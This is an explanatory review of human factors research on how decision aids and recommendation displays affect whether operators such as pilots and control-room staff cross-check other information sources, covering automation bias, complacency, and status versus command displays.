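# Displays that keep operators checking other information sources when a machine gives advice

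## Operators, decision aids and the sources they are expected to check

People who monitor aircraft, ships, industrial plants or patients often work with software that recommends an answer. The software saves effort, but someone who used to gather evidence and reach a conclusion may now mostly judge the software's conclusion, leaving relevant instruments and reports unread. Since the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked for displays that keep operators checking those other sources.

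When weather, a technical failure or a medical emergency prevents a flight from reaching its destination, the pilots must choose another airport, which is called a diversion. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a computer tool for diversions and studied how 32 professional pilots used it. A map shows the airports around the aircraft. A table below it lists each airport's runway and weather, the flying time to it and the fuel that would remain on arrival. A side panel holds the unprocessed information: runway data, weather reports, and official notices about problems such as closed runways, broken equipment or drones near the airport. In one version, the pilots enter the type of emergency, and the software ranks the airports and marks up to three as recommended.

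The ranking follows preset criteria, such as a minimum amount of fuel left on arrival at the airport. Pilots can edit the criteria, and yellow or red highlights show where an airport barely meets one or fails it. But a fact that no criterion covers doesn't affect the ranking, so pilots still have to read the notices and weather reports and ask whether this emergency has some feature that the criteria leave out. They also have to ask how far to trust the inputs. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested an older flight-planning system with airline pilots. Its computer planned as if weather forecasts were certain to be correct, so it could propose a poor route. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, expect such gaps in the computer's knowledge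 for any complex real-world task.

On November 4, 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed during the climb out of Singapore, and debris from it damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) describe the crew's response in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA memorandum. For more than 90 minutes the crew responded to alerts on the aircraft's central monitoring display, which lists failures along with the actions to take. The display could not adapt its instructions to the context of the failures, and it often directed the crew to repeat actions while a fuel leak put the aircraft more and more out of balance. Eventually the pilots set the action items aside and worked out which systems still worked. That gave them a workable plan, and they landed safely.

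### The basic terms

An *operator* is a person who monitors a situation and decides what to do, such as a pilot, naval officer, plant controller or clinician. A *decision aid* is software that helps the operator judge the situation or choose an action. A *recommendation* is the answer or action that the aid proposes. *Raw data* are readings, reports or images that the aid has not yet interpreted. An operator makes a *cross-check* by comparing a recommendation with an independent source before acting on it.

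The hardest part of that last definition to meet is independence. If the recommended route and the weather map are both based on the same forecast, the pilot can't use their agreement to judge whether the forecast is right. The pilot can check it against a report from another aircraft that has just flown through the area. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a similar example in the automation chapter of its 2003 human factors design standard. Software that predicts conflicts between aircraft may fail because its algorithm is faulty or because one of the two radars feeding it supplies bad data, and the operator needs to be able to tell which.

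*Automation bias* refers to errors people make because they rely on an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. In an *omission error*, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a *commission error*, the operator follows the aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. For example, if an official notice reports a closed runway, a pilot who misses the closure because the software gave no warning has made an omission error. A pilot who accepts the software's recommendation of that airport, even though the notice is one tap away, has made a commission error.

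*Complacency* is a lapse in monitoring. Because an automated process usually works, the operator checks it less often than its actual failure rate would justify and misses a fault. This can happen even when the machine makes no recommendation, as when a controller stops looking at an automatically regulated pump.

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. The distinction goes back to a broader scheme by Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse and equated misuse with overreliance. Display designers need to consider both errors, since a display that made operators suspicious of everything would prevent overreliance but cause underreliance. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias, in which the aid's output replaces the operator's own search for information. For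 example, an operator may check every source carefully, find nothing wrong because the evidence is ambiguous, and accept a bad recommendation anyway.

Experimenters measuring automation bias have to separate it from ordinary mistakes. To do this, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, counts cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer, a method it takes from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. Comparing judgements before and after the advice shows the software's influence. However, the method captures only commission errors, and it works only if people form a judgement before they see the advice, which many real decision aids don't require.

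### Four stages of automation

Decision aids differ in which part of the work they take over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The middle columns below give cockpit examples from Mosier and colleagues, and the last column applies the stages to the diversion.

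| Stage | Less automation | More automation | In a diversion, the software might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | General alarm | Alert for a specific system | Collect weather reports and notices for nearby airports |
| Analysing information | Integrated display | Suggested diagnosis | Highlight airports with a wet runway or little fuel margin |
| Choosing an action | A choice of options | A command, such as "climb, climb" | Recommend one airport |
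| Carrying out the action | Acts after the operator consents | Acts on its own | Enter the new route |

A *status display* belongs to the first two stages because it shows the software's information about the situation and leaves the action to the operator. A *command display* belongs to the third because it shows the operator what action to take. When an aircraft flies into ice, a status display might show where ice has built up, and a command display might show the countermeasure. Sarter and Schroeder tested both types of display for icing in 2001.

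Earlier schemes did not capture this difference well. Several researchers ranked automation on a single scale of about ten levels, from a human who decides everything to a computer that does everything. Mosier and colleagues point out that one such scale, by Endsley and Kaber (1999), does not distinguish between the ways software gathers, combines and analyses information. Two aids could be placed at the same level even if one showed the operator a clear layout of the evidence and the other showed none of it.

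The higher levels of automation further down the table generally reduce the operator's work and speed up the response. They also tend to reduce the operator's awareness of what is going on, and can make the automation's errors more harmful, particularly the first time it fails. The distinction between status and command is less clear than the labels suggest. A suggested diagnosis belongs to the second stage and names no action, but it is already a conclusion drawn from the evidence, and an operator can accept it unchecked just as easily as a command.

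### Why operators stop looking

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. They saw complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a problem of judgement, in which people take mental shortcuts. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to each.

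Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Operators in that position have to neglect something, and they tend to neglect the task that a machine seems to be handling well. The same shortage of attention can produce either kind of automation bias. Operators may miss a fault the aid doesn't report because they haven't looked at the gauge that would reveal it, or follow a wrong recommendation because they haven't read the report that contradicts it. In the model Parasuraman and Manzey propose, the extent of complacency and bias depends on the person, the situation and the automation, and on how these interact.

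Divided attention does not fully explain automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites evidence that the bias also occurs when people have only one task. Difficulty in verifying the software's output may be a separate cause. Findings on time pressure also conflict, so they do not consistently show that busier operators are more biased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, gives two further reasons why people follow wrong advice. They regard the system as better than themselves, and they prefer mental shortcuts, which the report calls a strong predictor of the bias. Both reasons could apply to people who have plenty of time and nothing else to do.

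Most of the classic evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and monitoring tasks with conventional automation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of it with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The report adds that the bias seems to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Of these factors, a designer can directly change only the interface.

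### Why designers turned to the display

Telling operators to stay alert and verify the machine's advice has a poor record. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. Experts are susceptible to both. The bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not guarantee a real cross-check.

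"Cannot prevent" still allows for some benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system among the possible mitigations, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on AI in safety-critical engineering, cites the 2010 review as showing that training *alone* does not prevent the errors. That reading is more useful to anyone designing a workplace. Still, if operators have too little attention to spare, that would explain why telling them to be vigilant does so little. It adds a duty without freeing any time for it, and it doesn't help them choose which source to check next. In a cockpit, the sources include navigation charts, official notices, recorded airport broadcasts, the aircraft's logs, checklists, and separate displays of radar returns, traffic and system status. Zhang and colleagues note that pilots' current tools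 for diversions are often cumbersome and not integrated with each other. Each check takes effort, which seems wasted whenever the aid is right.

Requiring a signature or a click on "accept" does not ensure that operators check other sources. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* points out that a record of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted output is correct. Nor does the record show whether the operator compared any sources before accepting.

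The FAA standard states that "user awareness of system state cannot be sustained passively" and requires designers to give operators an active role, however much of the work is automated. The data operators need must be easy to reach, and the system should let them check its inputs.

Operators may not check a source even when it is easy to access. On September 28, 2007, a cockpit light came on shortly after American Airlines Flight 1400 took off from St. Louis, signalling that an engine's starter valve was open. The pilots were unsure what the light meant, but they did not open the relevant checklist in their onboard handbook, and nothing in the cockpit linked the light to that checklist. Moments later the engine fire alert sounded, apparently to the first officer's surprise. This was not automation bias, because no decision aid had offered the pilots a conclusion.

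Designers have tried to supply that connection in three ways. *Integration* puts the data needed for one judgement into a single view, so that the operator does not have to collect them from several screens and combine them from memory. *Attention management* uses signals, such as a highlighted row or a flashing symbol, to direct the operator to a place or source worth checking. *Reorientation* prompts the operator to review the whole situation, at set intervals or after some trigger, to counter *fixation*, which means staying with one source, task or hypothesis and neglecting relevant information elsewhere.

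"Periodic reorientation" is not an established term and describes several techniques. One is to hand an automated task back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates human performance, treats this as a well-documented way to prevent complacency. Another could be a timed prompt to review all the instruments. Operators do the task again with the first technique but only look at the instruments with the second, so a good result with one is weak evidence for the other.

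## How a suggested answer narrows what people consider

Layton and colleagues used their flight-planning system to study how computer-generated routes affect the data pilots look at and the alternatives they explore. The 30 volunteers flew for eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience.

The system used two screens. One showed a map of the United States on which pilots could display storms, fronts, clouds and winds, as they were or as forecast for an hour later. The other listed the turbulence along each leg of a route and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

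The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions. Pilots in the *sketching group* drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out altitudes, times and fuel. Pilots in the *request group* could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. Pilots in the *automatic group* had both tools and saw a computer-generated route as soon as each case began. By default, that route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

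### Fewer alternatives and less doubt about the forecast

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storm tops reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so the pilots had to go around. All 30 chose to pass to the north. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the request and automatic groups took the computer's route. Only two of the ten sketching pilots picked that route, while six kept farther from the storm.

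The groups also differed in how many routes they explored before choosing. Four sketching pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other 20 pilots did. Six sketching pilots explored more than one route, counting separate routes on the same side, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. All these differences were statistically significant.

Layton and colleagues trace the safer routes to a choice at one navigation point, labelled DPR. From there, a pilot could continue along the northern side of the storm or save fuel by starting to turn towards the destination. A pilot sketching a northern route had to make this choice. He zoomed in on the area and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. This led him to consider what would happen if the storm moved farther north or east than forecast, and he took the safer leg.

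The 18 pilots who accepted the computer's route never had to make that choice. They looked at the completed route on the national map, often without displaying the airways, and concluded that it looked fine. One noted that the route was shorter and left plenty of fuel, and selected it without mentioning whether the forecast might be wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the general pattern as reasoning backward from a recommended decision.

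This explanation rests partly on what the pilots said aloud, and a pilot may have had doubts that he didn't voice. But it fits the routes they chose and the record of what they opened. Nine pilots in the sketching group, ten in the request group and nine in the automatic group looked at the weather radar. In the same order, the counts were nine, eight and nine for the fronts, and seven, five and six for the winds. The only clear difference was in the map of airways, which all ten sketching pilots displayed, compared with only five pilots in the automatic group. So most of the pilots who accepted the computer's route had looked at the storm, but they asked different questions about it than the sketching pilots did.

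The researchers had overlooked the same question. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not foresee that this would affect the choice of route in Case 1. They take this as a reason to work through each scenario in detail and test designs on real users instead of relying on general predictions.

In Case 1, the computer's route and the more cautious routes were all reasonable. Two of the pilots who sketched routes used more fuel than the computer's route required, because they left the original route too late. To find out whether narrowing leads to bad decisions, the researchers needed a case in which the computer's suggestion was bad.

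### When the suggested route was poor

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Under the default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route. That route ran between two severe storms that could have merged, and it passed very close to where another intense storm was forecast. The computer still proposed it because it treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer produced a western route, which the researchers considered much more reasonable.

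One pilot in the sketching group, three in the request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Smith and colleagues summarise this result as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the difference is weak evidence on its own because it compares four pilots with one, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. If the sketching and automatic versions had the same effect, and five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either, random assignment would still put at least four of the five in the same group about 30% of the time.

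Surprisingly, the pilots in the automatic group explored more than the others in Case 3. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes of more than one general kind, such as one on each side of a storm.

| Case | Sketching group | Request group | Automatic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
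| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Part of the reversal may come from how the routes were counted. A pilot in the automatic group started with one computer-generated route, so he needed to add only one in the other direction to have two, while a sketching pilot had to draw both. Still, the nine pilots in Case 3 did look for an alternative, and four of the ten in their group ended up with the poor suggestion.

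The pilots' comments show how this could happen. Several in the automatic group saw the eastern route and then produced a western one. They rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They saw no third option, so they went back to the eastern route, and they showed no sign of having considered how the storms beside it might develop. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of shortcut *elimination by aspects*, in which a person discards an option because it fails on one criterion, without comparing the options as a whole. One pilot who chose the eastern route this way said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one.

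These pilots considered their own alternative as well as the computer's route, but they treated the two differently. They dropped their own over a single fault and fell back on the computer's. This kind of narrowing is harder to spot than a failure to look for alternatives, and a rule requiring pilots to consider at least one other route would not have prevented it.

Layton and colleagues object to explaining such results by overreliance or excessive trust, which they call "rather shallow labels". By definition, the four pilots in the automatic group who took the eastern route did overrely on the computer, but a designer can't tell from that word what to change. Pilots went wrong in Case 1 by never zooming in on one leg of the route and in Case 3 by comparing two routes unevenly, and those problems call for different displays.

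### What the sketching pilots missed

The other results make it hard to argue that operators should do the work themselves without seeing a recommendation. In Case 2, a solid line of storms lay across a flight from Oakland to Joliet. The gap to the south looked easier to reach because the southern storm appeared smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes without a recommendation went south, compared with one of the other 20 pilots. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots didn't know about the headwinds because they had not opened the wind display.

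In Case 3, one sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. Others made as many as six attempts before settling on a route. Some pilots planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current one, apparently without realising which map they were looking at.

The sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route did so without any suggestion from the computer. At each navigation point he picked the next one by its distance from the nearest storm, so he was already heading east in his plan before he had compared the eastern and western routes. Afterwards he too said the western route was clearly better. Planning one leg at a time had made the sketching pilots more careful in Case 1, but here it led one of them to make the same mistake as the computer.

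In Case 4, a single storm near Dallas lay in the path of a flight to New Orleans. The northern route was slightly quicker, but the storm was drifting toward it. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, which is too small a difference to mean much. Ten of the 30 pilots chose a southern route, though it took three more minutes and about 2% more fuel. The researchers suggest that the version of the system mattered less here because there were far fewer plausible routes.

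Layton and colleagues therefore argue that keeping a person involved is not enough to prevent bad plans. They propose having the computer search for routes in ways that still make the pilot look at the evidence. It could, for instance, dim every airway that passes through more than light turbulence and leave the pilot to find a way through the rest. Or it could generate the best route north of a storm and the best one south of it, so the pilot has to compare them. They also recommend integrated displays, which might have drawn attention to the headwinds in Case 2. They did not test any of these changes, and they warn that pilots could fixate on the routes the computer offered and miss a better one.

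*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reported on dispatchers and pilots together. It concludes that a computer's suggested answer, if it appears early in a person's own evaluation of a problem, can significantly affect how they assess the situation and evaluate possible solutions.

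That is a problem for any system that relies on a person to catch the computer's mistakes, because the computer has already influenced that person's judgement. The work with dispatchers extends the research to a second profession, but it is not independent confirmation, because the same group ran both experiments with the same planning system.

### Measuring what operators check

The researchers in the flight-planning experiment recorded which weather displays each pilot opened. The groups barely differed on this measure, even in Case 1, where they chose different routes and explored different numbers of alternatives. The measure is too coarse because it doesn't distinguish a pilot who glances at the radar once from one who studies it for two minutes, or show whether either of them opened the display that mattered.

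Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a more exact measure in a simulated control room. Their participants, all engineering students, supervised a space capsule's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an alarm went off. The participant had to find the cause and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

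The simulation hid its raw data, which were tank levels, flows and history graphs. Participants had to click on an item to see it for ten seconds, and the computer logged each click. The researchers had worked out in advance which two to four readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The most complicated faults required participants to operate the system in certain ways and watch what happened.

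From this they calculated the *share of necessary checks*, which is the number of necessary readings a person opened between the alarm and the first repair order, divided by the total number necessary. Someone who opened three out of four scored 75%. For the most complicated faults, the required interventions also counted as checks.

Whether people open the necessary readings is a better measure of checking than total clicks, because people can open fewer displays without checking any less well. In the first experiment, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful but kept opening nearly all of the necessary ones. Total clicks would have made them look increasingly careless. Manzey and colleagues see the change as efficient, since the participants had learned which readings they could do without.

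However, the measure requires a complete list of necessary checks. A researcher can write one for a simulated capsule with nine possible malfunctions, but writing one for the flight to San Antonio would be much harder because experienced pilots could reasonably disagree about what they needed to know.

### Three ways to follow a wrong diagnosis

The first experiment had 56 participants in four groups of 14. One group worked without a decision aid, and the other three had software that diagnosed each fault. For the first of these three groups, the software gave only the diagnosis. For the second, it also listed the actions to take, and for the third, it carried out the actions once the participant agreed. The researchers told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

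After one 40-minute block of manual work, the three groups used the aid for three blocks. Each block had six faults, and the aid diagnosed every one correctly. Participants who used the aid made the right diagnosis almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for those without it, and they found the faults faster. They also kept checking, opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings. They checked less for complicated faults, and for the most complicated ones, the group with the most automation skipped more of the necessary steps than the other two groups.

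A seventh fault occurred at the end of the third block with the aid, and this time the aid's diagnosis was wrong. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people without an aid diagnosed it correctly. The number of people who made this error did not differ significantly between the three aided groups (six, seven and five people), which had different amounts of automation.

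According to the click log, only seven of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error, but had spent less time on each than the people who caught it. The two groups had been equally quick when the diagnosis was correct, but only those who caught the error slowed down to examine the readings when it was wrong.

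Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the 11 had looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. They thought the participants were unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, which clearly contradicted the diagnosis, because they were well trained. Time per reading is indirect evidence, so the researchers tested the idea in a second experiment with 88 participants, using only the most automated version of the aid.

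This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which diagnosis the aid had given, which readings the participant had opened and how those readings related to each other. By comparing the answers with the click log, they could separate three ways of going wrong. Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings, so their cross-check was incomplete.
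- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly recall what they showed. This was looking without taking in.
- One had opened all of them and described them correctly, but followed the diagnosis anyway. This was discounting contrary data, and the participant could give no clear reason for it.

Of the 77 people who caught the error, only four could not recall all the necessary readings. The contrast is striking, but it depends on very few errors, and memory is an imperfect guide to what someone noticed at the time. Three of the four people with faulty recall said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis would have led them to expect, when it had actually been much too low. They may have misread the display. Or they may have read it correctly, dismissed it and later remembered what the diagnosis implied, which would group them with the person who discounted the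 data.

Counting checks can't separate these errors. For example, suppose a decision aid recommends an airport, and pilots need both the weather report and the official notices to verify the recommendation. The weather is fine, but according to a notice, the only runway is closed.

| Pilot | What the pilot does | Share of necessary checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the weather report and never opens the notices | 50% | Accepts |
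| B | Reads both, but assumes that the notice is out of date | 100% | Accepts |
| C | Opens both, but skims the notice without registering the closure | 100% | Accepts |
| D | Reads both and understands that the runway is closed | 100% | Rejects |

Only pilot A's score shows a problem. Pilots B and C also need help, but they get the same perfect score as pilot D. A reminder to open the notices would help pilot A but not B or C. A display that made the closure stand out might help pilot C, and one that showed when the notice was issued and whether it was still in force might help pilot B.

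Across the two simulation experiments, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened every reading they needed to refute it. A display that only got people to open more sources could therefore have prevented at most 13 of those errors. In earlier experiments by the same laboratory on a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked properly. The proportions of the three kinds of error therefore vary, and nobody has established what they are in real control rooms.

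### Gaze, time and planted faults

In many workplaces, operators can always see their instruments without clicking on anything. Researchers can then use eye tracking to record where operators look and for how long. This can show that an operator never looked at an instrument, but not whether an operator who did look at it understood it. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which airline pilots in a simulator looked at the indicator for the mode of their automated flight system and still got the mode wrong.

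How long someone looks at a reading is more informative than whether they looked at it, especially when researchers compare the time with that person's usual behaviour. In the capsule experiment, people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2008 study by Schriver and colleagues, who found that when a failure was present, expert pilots gave more attention to the cues that revealed it, and that more attention to those cues went with more accurate decisions. Looking for longer may help people notice a contradiction, or it may be a response to having already noticed something odd.

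The most direct test is to plant a fault without warning and see whether people detect it. In Manzey's version, the machine gave a wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones. This measures the most important outcome, whether the operator catches the machine's mistake, but does little to explain why an operator misses it, so the researchers also needed the click log and the questions.

The test is also hard to repeat on the same person, because encountering a wrong diagnosis changes how people behave. In the second experiment, half of the 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, two of those 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between. Researchers studying responses to a first failure therefore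 get one yes-or-no result from each person, which helps explain why so many findings in this field depend on a handful of errors.

Asking people how much they trust the aid is quicker than measuring what they check, but it cannot replace that measurement. Among participants who worked the longer sessions, trust fell sharply after an early failure, then slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they did not check correspondingly less. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for participants who had seen no early failure. From trust ratings alone, the effect of the failure would have seemed to be wearing off.

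### Measuring reliance on AI

Experiments with AI advice usually record what a person decided and compare it with the advice and the correct answer, rather than measuring what the person considered. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such experiments, nearly all recent, on *appropriate reliance*, which means that people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They found no agreed way to measure it.

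The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. Eight studies recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice. None of these measures shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Someone who accepts every answer without reading the questions will also get 90 right. So will someone who reads each question carefully, accepts 85 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second person caught any of the AI's mistakes.

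Measuring overreliance (trusting AI too much) separately from underreliance (ignoring good advice) shows whether a display helps people judge advice or just makes them reject more of it. In a study that measured only overreliance, a display that made people reject all advice would look like a success. Of the 22 studies, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

Even a separate count can mislead, because a person who accepts a wrong answer from the AI might have reached it anyway. Case 3 of the flight-planning experiment has this weakness. One sketching pilot chose the eastern route unaided, so some of the four pilots in the automatic group might also have chosen it without help, and the experiment's results don't show which ones.

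Twenty of the 22 studies compared people's decisions before and after the advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* does. Ten studies then calculated *relative AI reliance*, which is how often people switched to the correct answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Nine calculated *relative self-reliance*, which is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show who influenced whom.

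These two measures are better for studying the effect of advice, but asking people for a first decision also changes the task. It makes them form their own view of the evidence, much as the sketching pilots had to.

The measures also depend only on decisions. Pilots A, B and C in the example would get identical scores because all three accepted the same bad recommendation, even though A never opened the notice, B dismissed it and C failed to take it in. Raees and Papangelis note that studies introduce features meant to make people think harder about AI advice but barely measure how people engage with those features. If such a feature reduces overreliance, people may have examined more evidence, or they may have become more suspicious of the AI in general. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of what people examined and a count of the correct advice they rejected.

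The review gives further reasons for caution about applying this research to professional operators. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, often crowd workers recruited online, and about a third simulated the AI instead of using a real system. Most measured one-off decisions, not how reliance develops with experience of a system. Nearly all the tasks had a single correct answer that a person could accept or reject, whereas much of the advice from newer generative systems may be partly right, or more useful to one person than to another. Flight plans don't have a single correct answer either. The pilots in Case 4, for example, disagreed about how much fuel it was worth burning to keep clear of a storm.

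## Describing the situation or telling the operator what to do

The flight-planning computer gave pilots a finished route, which makes it a command display. A status display would have shown where the storm was heading and how strong the winds were on each side, and left the pilots to choose the route. Since 1990, several groups of researchers have compared the two by giving people the same task with one kind of display or the other and making the software wrong part of the time.

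Crocoll and Coury published an early comparison of status information and recommendations in 1990. Each of their 32 participants had to identify aircraft with one of these aids, both, or neither. The type of aid made a difference when the aid was wrong, and performance then suffered least among people who had only status information.

The people with both aids had everything the status group had, yet they coped worse with errors. Since the errors also hurt the status group, the status information was presumably wrong on those occasions too. People with both aids would then have seen two outputs that agreed and shared the same fault, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The result suggests that printing the software's own diagnosis next to a recommendation may not make the recommendation safe, though the study had only about eight people per group.

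Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made a similar comparison in a simulated military command post, where 18 participants decided which targets to engage. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended engagements in different ways. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Participants decided faster with reliable automation than when working manually. At 80% reliability, wrong output reduced participants' accuracy more with the three recommending aids than with the information aid. At 60%, it reduced accuracy with both kinds.

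The advantage of status information therefore depended on how often the software was right. One possible explanation for the 80% result is that people check an aid less when it has usually been right, so they act on its wrong recommendations. The 60% result shows that a status display doesn't protect operators from bad data, because they still choose an action based on what it shows. Rovira and colleagues advise designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to provide information support, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

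### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice can cause an aircraft's wing or tailplane to stall, which means it stops producing enough lift. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. Recovering from a tailplane stall generally requires pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps, so the remedy for one stall can make the other worse.

Pilots often have little information when they decide which kind of ice is on the aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% of respondents said they mainly detected ice by looking for it. That doesn't work well at night or for the tailplane, which pilots may be unable to see. Pilots returned 386 of the 6,407 questionnaires, so the percentage may not represent regional pilots in general, but the limits on what a pilot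 can see apply to all of them.

Bragg and colleagues were developing software to estimate the effect of ice from changes in how the aircraft flew. They expected it to have some trouble telling ice from other causes of those changes. In their simulations, for example, long atmospheric waves could push an aircraft down in a way that resembled the loss of performance from icing. They also had to choose between a status display and a command display.

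In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both options with 27 commercial pilots, nine in each of three groups. The status group saw where the ice was, the command group saw how to respond, and the baseline group had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane, and four with no ice. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so pilots had a physical cue independent of the aid. Overall, the aids were accurate 70% of the time.

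Both aids helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no aid at all. Bragg and colleagues chart how often pilots stalled:

| Condition | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate aid | 18% |
| Inaccurate aid | 89% |

The chart does not separate the two displays, so it can't show how much worse the command display was. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was particularly harmful with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. But the status display was also dangerous, because a pilot who wrongly believes that the ice is on the tail will choose the wrong recovery even if the software doesn't recommend it.

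At 70% accuracy, the aid would have been wrong on about six of 20 approaches, so the pilots had plenty of chances to learn that it made mistakes. But in the space-capsule experiment, one early failure was enough to make most people check carefully for the rest of the session. The icing pilots may have known they should check but lacked the time, or they may have found the shaking too ambiguous to overrule the display. In either case, a clearer sign of where the ice was would be more useful than a reminder to be sceptical.

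The researchers drew two rather different conclusions from this experiment. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, say that a command display may be preferable when a pilot has to respond at once, for example to a stall, even if the display is sometimes wrong. They say a status display may be preferable when the pilot has more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These considerations conflict in a stall close to the ground, where the pilot has no time and a wrong action can be fatal.

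### Reasoning back from an action

The usual explanation for the extra drawback of a command display comes from a 1992 paper by Andre and Wickens. People normally notice something, work out what it means and then choose what to do. A command display gives them the action first, so to check it they have to work out what situation would justify it and then find out whether they are in that situation. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, quote Andre and Wickens as saying that the user must "traverse the display processing stages in the reverse order".

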